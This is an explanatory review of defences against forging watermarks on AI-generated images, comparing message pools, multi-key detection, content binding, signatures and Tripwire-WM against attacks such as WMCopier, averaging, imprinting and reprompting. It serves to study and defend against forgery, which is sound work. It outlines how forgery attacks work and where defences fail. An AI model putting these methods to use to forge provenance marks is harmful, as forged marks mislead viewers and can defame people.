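Three defences have stopped WMCopier in published tests: a large pool of messages, the Tree-Ring watermark and a newer scheme called CSGuard. But researchers have forged Tree-Ring marks with other methods, and nobody has yet tried WMCopier on some of the most promising designs.

### Looking for fragile marks

Forged watermarks tend to survive distortion less well than genuine ones. Dong and colleagues measured how accurately the bits of both could be read after compression, blurring, brightening and added noise. The largest gap was for Stable Signature under blur, where genuine marks kept 87% bit accuracy and forged ones 65–68%. For RivaGAN under noise, the gap was about 10 percentage points. For DWT-DCT it was small, and after brightening, the forged marks had slightly higher bit accuracy than the genuine ones.

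The Stable Signature comparison is slightly imperfect. The scheme can't mark existing pictures, so the genuine scores come from generated images, while most of the forgeries were on photographs. But this difference in content probably explains little of the gap, because forgeries on DiffusionDB's generated images also scored only 65% under blur.

A provider could use this weakness by adding noise to every image that passes the watermark check and rejecting those that lose too many watermark bits. Dong and colleagues found that this test fails when genuine images are already slightly damaged. When they added faint noise to the genuine images before the test, they could no longer distinguish genuine images from forgeries by their scores. A threshold strict enough to catch the forgeries would also reject many genuine images. Shared pictures often have such damage, so a provider would often face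 this problem.

### Choosing from a pool of messages

WMCopier relies on training images that share one message, so Dong and colleagues suggest that the provider choose each image's message at random from a fixed pool. The detector then accepts an image if its message matches any in the pool.

The two versions of the paper give different results for this defence. In the May 2025 version, a pool of 100 messages cut forgery success to 73–78%, but success rose to 93–96% when the attacker trained on 20,000 images instead of 5,000. According to the Paper Notes summary of the October version, success fell to 0% with pools of 50 and 100, and more training data did not help the attacker.

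The threshold probably explains the difference. A detector that compares an image with 100 messages gives an unmarked image 100 chances to match by luck. Suppose the messages are random, have 32 bits each, and the detector accepts 22 matching bits, the 5% threshold for a single message. An unmarked image then has a 2.5% chance of matching any one message, and its chance of matching at least one is

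1 − (1 − 0.025)^100 ≈ 92%

The May version names neither the watermarking scheme nor the threshold it used for pools, so this calculation rests on assumptions. But it comes close to most of the published figures:

| Messages in pool | Training images | Forgeries: bit accuracy | Forgeries: accepted | Unmarked images: expected best match | Unmarked images: expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
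| 10 | 5,000 | 76–84% | 79–97% | 64% | 22% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 70% | 75–80% | 70% | 72% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 70% | 73–78% | 72% | 92% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 72–73% | 93–96% | 72% | 92% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 72% | 94–95% | 72% | 92% |

With ten messages, the attack still worked, and the forgeries did much better than chance. With 50 or more, they did about as well as unmarked images would, or worse. With 100 messages and 5,000 images, the forgeries passed less often than the calculation predicts. The model may have put a similar blend of marks on every image, which would mean the bits were not independent.

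To keep false positives below 5% with 100 messages, the detector would need about 26 of 32 bits to match, or 81%. The May test can't have used that threshold if its messages had 32 bits. If 93% of the forgeries had matched at least 26 bits, their average bit accuracy would have been at least 75%, but it was about 72%.

At one false positive in a million, a pool of 100 needs 31 matching bits, and a typical forgery in the May test matched about 23. Based on the May figures, we would therefore expect a success rate of 0% at the stricter threshold. The October result is the more credible of the two, even though it comes from a summary. The attack probably appeared to recover with more data because the threshold was lenient.

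The defence has little downside at that level, because the provider would need 30 matching bits even with a single message. Its main weakness is that an attacker might find a way to sort the images by message and train on one group. With a pool of 100 messages, the attacker would need about 500,000 images to get 5,000 with the same message, which would cost around $20,000 at the price Dong and colleagues estimate. The message also has to change from image to image, because if each customer had a fixed message, an attacker could use one account to collect training images that all carry the same message.

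### Accepting exactly one key

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) uses several secret keys instead of several messages. The provider marks each image with one randomly chosen key, and the detector tests for every key. It accepts the image only if exactly one key gives a positive result. An attacker who learns from images marked with different keys tends to copy several marks, so two or more positive results are evidence of forgery.

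They also raise each key's threshold to account for the number of tests. With four keys, they allow each key a false positive rate of about 0.25% to keep the total at 1%.

In the image test, Yang's averaging attack on Tree-Ring succeeded 100% of the time with one key and 2% with four, while the detector missed no more than 2% of genuine images. When the attacker averaged only five images, 45% of the forgeries passed, probably because so few images may contain mostly one key. But those forgeries were visibly poor, at about 17 decibels.

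The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. If each of r keys gives a positive result independently, with the same probability p, the chance that exactly one does is

r · p · (1 − p)^(r − 1)

With four keys, an attacker who has the best value of p can succeed 42% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can separate the images by key. In tests on text watermarks, attackers who had examples labelled by key succeeded 65% of the time. Attackers who had no labels and grouped the samples themselves succeeded between 0% and 62% of the time, depending on the watermark and what they knew about it.

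Aremu and colleagues did not test WMCopier. Their rule would add little to a large pool of messages that share one detector, because two random messages differ in about half their bits and no image could closely match both. The rule is better suited to schemes such as Tree-Ring, where each key has its own pattern. It does not protect against an attacker who copies the mark from a single image, because that image carries only one key.

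### Marks in the starting noise

WMCopier failed to forge Tree-Ring watermarks. The detector accepted none of the forgeries at a threshold that allows 1% false positives, and 3–6% at a threshold that allows 5%, about the rate expected for unmarked images. Dong and colleagues suggest that semantic watermarks like Tree-Ring are hard to forge because they are closely tied to what the image shows.

That explanation is doubtful, because even plain averaging can forge Tree-Ring. Aremu and colleagues' averaging forgeries reached only about 22 decibels, while WMCopier's failed attempts reached 32–34. WMCopier may fail because it changes the image less, or because it takes the image only part of the way to noise, short of the level where Tree-Ring places its pattern.

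Müller and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can also forge these marks from one image. The attacker runs inversion on a marked image with a publicly available diffusion model, called the surrogate, and recovers an approximation of its starting noise. There are then two ways to use it:

- **Reprompting:** the attacker generates a new picture from the same noise with a different prompt.
- **Imprinting:** the attacker makes small changes to an existing picture until inversion leads back to nearly the same noise.

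Neither imprinting nor reprompting needs the key. Cao and colleagues point out that reprompting works because the watermark is in the noise, not in the prompt or the finished pixels. *PP-Mark* (2026) later tested imprinting on 100 pairs of images. The detector accepted 92–97% of the Tree-Ring forgeries at a 1% false positive rate, and all the Gaussian Shading forgeries. The attacker had the same model as the provider, which is the easiest case for an attack.

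Marks that the provider adds after generation aren't safe from single-image forgery either. Souček and colleagues train a model to score how likely an image is to contain a watermark, so it learns to recognize unnatural traces. The attacker uses the score to adjust a marked image until the mark is gone, subtracts the result from the marked image to estimate the watermark signal, and adds that estimate to another picture. A provider therefore can't rely on making large collections of marked images expensive or hard to get, because that would slow down WMCopier but not these attacks.

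*CSGuard* (2026) describes another scheme that marks images during generation and tests it directly against WMCopier. The forgeries reached 53.5% bit accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and none passed as genuine.

### Binding the mark to the picture

Content binding makes a mark valid only on the picture that carries it. CoverLock, which Dong, Li and Wang propose in the paper that introduced residual transferability, adds this to an existing watermark without retraining it:

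1. A neural network computes a string of bits from the picture, called its code. Training teaches the network to give a picture and its compressed or cropped copy nearly the same code, and to give different pictures different codes.
2. The provider combines the code with the message by an operation called XOR, which flips each message bit where the code has a 1.
3. The ordinary encoder embeds the result in the picture.
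4. To check an image, the detector reads the embedded bits, computes the code again from the image and applies XOR a second time. On a genuine image this undoes the flips and recovers the message.

If someone moves the mark to another picture, the code no longer fits. About half the bits come out wrong, and the image fails.

Dong, Li and Wang tested CoverLock on CIN, MBRS and VINE, three schemes whose marks transfer easily. With thresholds set for one false positive in a million, the average forgery success rate was 0.24% when the attacker had the exact residual of one image, 0.02% with Yang's averaging method and 0.06% with Souček's. They also trained a classifier to recognise forgeries, but it missed 65% of Souček's because each attack leaves different traces.

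The price is lower resistance to ordinary damage. A wrong bit in the recomputed code causes a wrong bit in the message, in addition to any errors in reading the mark itself. Across six distortions, average bit accuracy fell as follows:

| Scheme | Without CoverLock | With CoverLock |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 99.4% | 94.6% |
| MBRS | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| VINE | 91.6% | 87.8% |

A drop of a few percentage points in bit accuracy matters when the detection threshold is strict. CIN's message has 30 bits, and at least 28 (93.3%) must match for the detector to accept an image. After cropping, CIN images protected by CoverLock matched 92.6% of bits on average, so the detector would miss many genuine ones.

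Dong, Li and Wang did not test CoverLock against WMCopier, because they assumed an attacker with only a few marked images. CoverLock might well stop it. It would embed different bits in images that carry the same message, so training a model on them would be something like training it on a huge pool of messages. But WMCopier has already forged marks that vary with the picture, as CoverLock's code does. A diffusion model could in principle learn how the code depends on the picture, although 5,000 examples seem far too few.

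An attacker who knew about CoverLock could ask the provider's service for thousands of images that resemble the target and train on those, which might make forgery easier if similar pictures have similar codes. The attacker could also try altering the target slightly until its code matches that of a marked image. CoverLock computes its codes from the features of DINOv2, a public image-recognition model, so the attacker would know part of the process, but not the small network that the provider trains on top. Dong, Li and Wang leave such attacks to future work.

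*MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a digital signature instead. A captioning model describes the picture, and the provider signs the description with a private key. The provider then hides the description and signature in the picture as a QR code. As with Content Credentials, anyone can check the signature, so there is no secret detector to protect.

A signature needs far more space than an ordinary message, and every bit must be recovered correctly. Zhou and colleagues tried to train HiDDeN to carry 512 bits, but it never learned to recover them accurately. They instead use a network whose steps can run in reverse, and rely on the QR code's built-in error correction. On undamaged images, the network recovered the hidden pattern perfectly, with image quality of about 34–35 decibels. They say the method withstands compression and similar changes only to a certain extent.

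WMCopier could hardly invent a valid signature, and a model trained on thousands of different QR codes would probably produce an unreadable blend. Copying one whole code from a genuine image is a more serious threat, because the signature stays valid in the new image. The checker can catch this only by comparing the signed description with the new picture, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a supplementary check. That comparison could miss a copied code if the description is vague, since "a man at a podium" would fit many pictures.

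### Flagging a forgery instead of only rejecting it

Most defences make a forged image look unmarked, so the provider never learns that someone tried to forge its watermark. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Tripwire-WM, a system that also flags the attempt.

One countermeasure builds on PRC and Gaussian Shading++, two watermarks in the starting noise that use a fresh pattern for each image. Without the key, nobody should be able to tell their images from unmarked ones in a reasonable amount of computing time. WMCopier should therefore have very little to learn from them, although the study doesn't test this, and other researchers have found weaknesses in PRC at practical settings. Single-image forgery still works, because the attacker copies the noise without needing to understand it.

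Each number in the starting noise has a sign, plus or minus, and a size. The two watermarks use only the signs, so Tripwire-WM writes a 128-bit description of the picture into the sizes. The generator first makes a draft picture, and a secret network computes the description from it. For each number in the noise, the system either keeps the size or swaps it for the one at the opposite percentile, so that a size at the 10th percentile becomes one at the 90th. These choices encode the description without changing the overall statistics of the noise. The generator makes the final picture from this altered noise.

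An attacker who copies the noise also copies the old description. The detector then finds a valid watermark whose description doesn't match the picture and reports a forgery. The signs also contain a serial number, so the provider can identify which of its images the attacker used. If a genuine picture is too damaged for its description to be read, the detector returns a separate verdict of "unverified" instead of reporting a forgery.

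Wang and colleagues compared Tripwire-WM with SemBind, an earlier method that ties the signs themselves to the picture's content. The table shows how many forgeries each detector accepted when the attacker had the provider's own model and the marked images came from everyday captions:

| Watermark | Reprompting | Imprinting |
|---|---|---|
| PRC alone | 95.6% | 99% |
| PRC with SemBind | 16.9% | 17% |
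| PRC with Tripwire-WM | 1.4% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading++ alone | 96.9% | 100% |
| Gaussian Shading++ with SemBind | 46.2% | 55% |
| Gaussian Shading++ with Tripwire-WM | 1.8% | 0% |

Tripwire-WM flagged about 94% of the reprompted forgeries and all the imprinted ones. The imprinting tests used 100 images per watermark, so the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Tripwire-WM raised false alarms on at most 1% of genuine images, even after blurring or compression. An earlier detector that looks for distortions in the recovered noise flagged 97–98% of blurred genuine images and only 20–24% of reprompted forgeries.

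The system did less well on a second set of prompts, written by Stable Diffusion users, where it accepted 11–13% of reprompted forgeries. Those prompts were less like the captions the secret network was trained on. The description is also coarse: it distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forgery that keeps the scene but changes the person could pass. This is a serious gap if the forger wants to defame someone. Generating each picture twice also doubles the time, from three seconds to six.

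Tripwire-WM also depends on keeping the description network secret. That network draws on three public image-recognition models, and an attacker who guessed one of them got at most 9% of forgeries accepted. An attacker who knew all three reached 60%, and one who had the network itself reached 83%. An extra check that lightly regenerates the image and computes the description again stopped all of these attacks, but Wang and colleagues did not test the check against an attacker who knew about it.

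They also assume that forgers can't query the detector. A provider that offers a public checker, as Google does, would have to limit queries, because a forger could keep adjusting an image and use the verdicts to learn what the secret network accepts.
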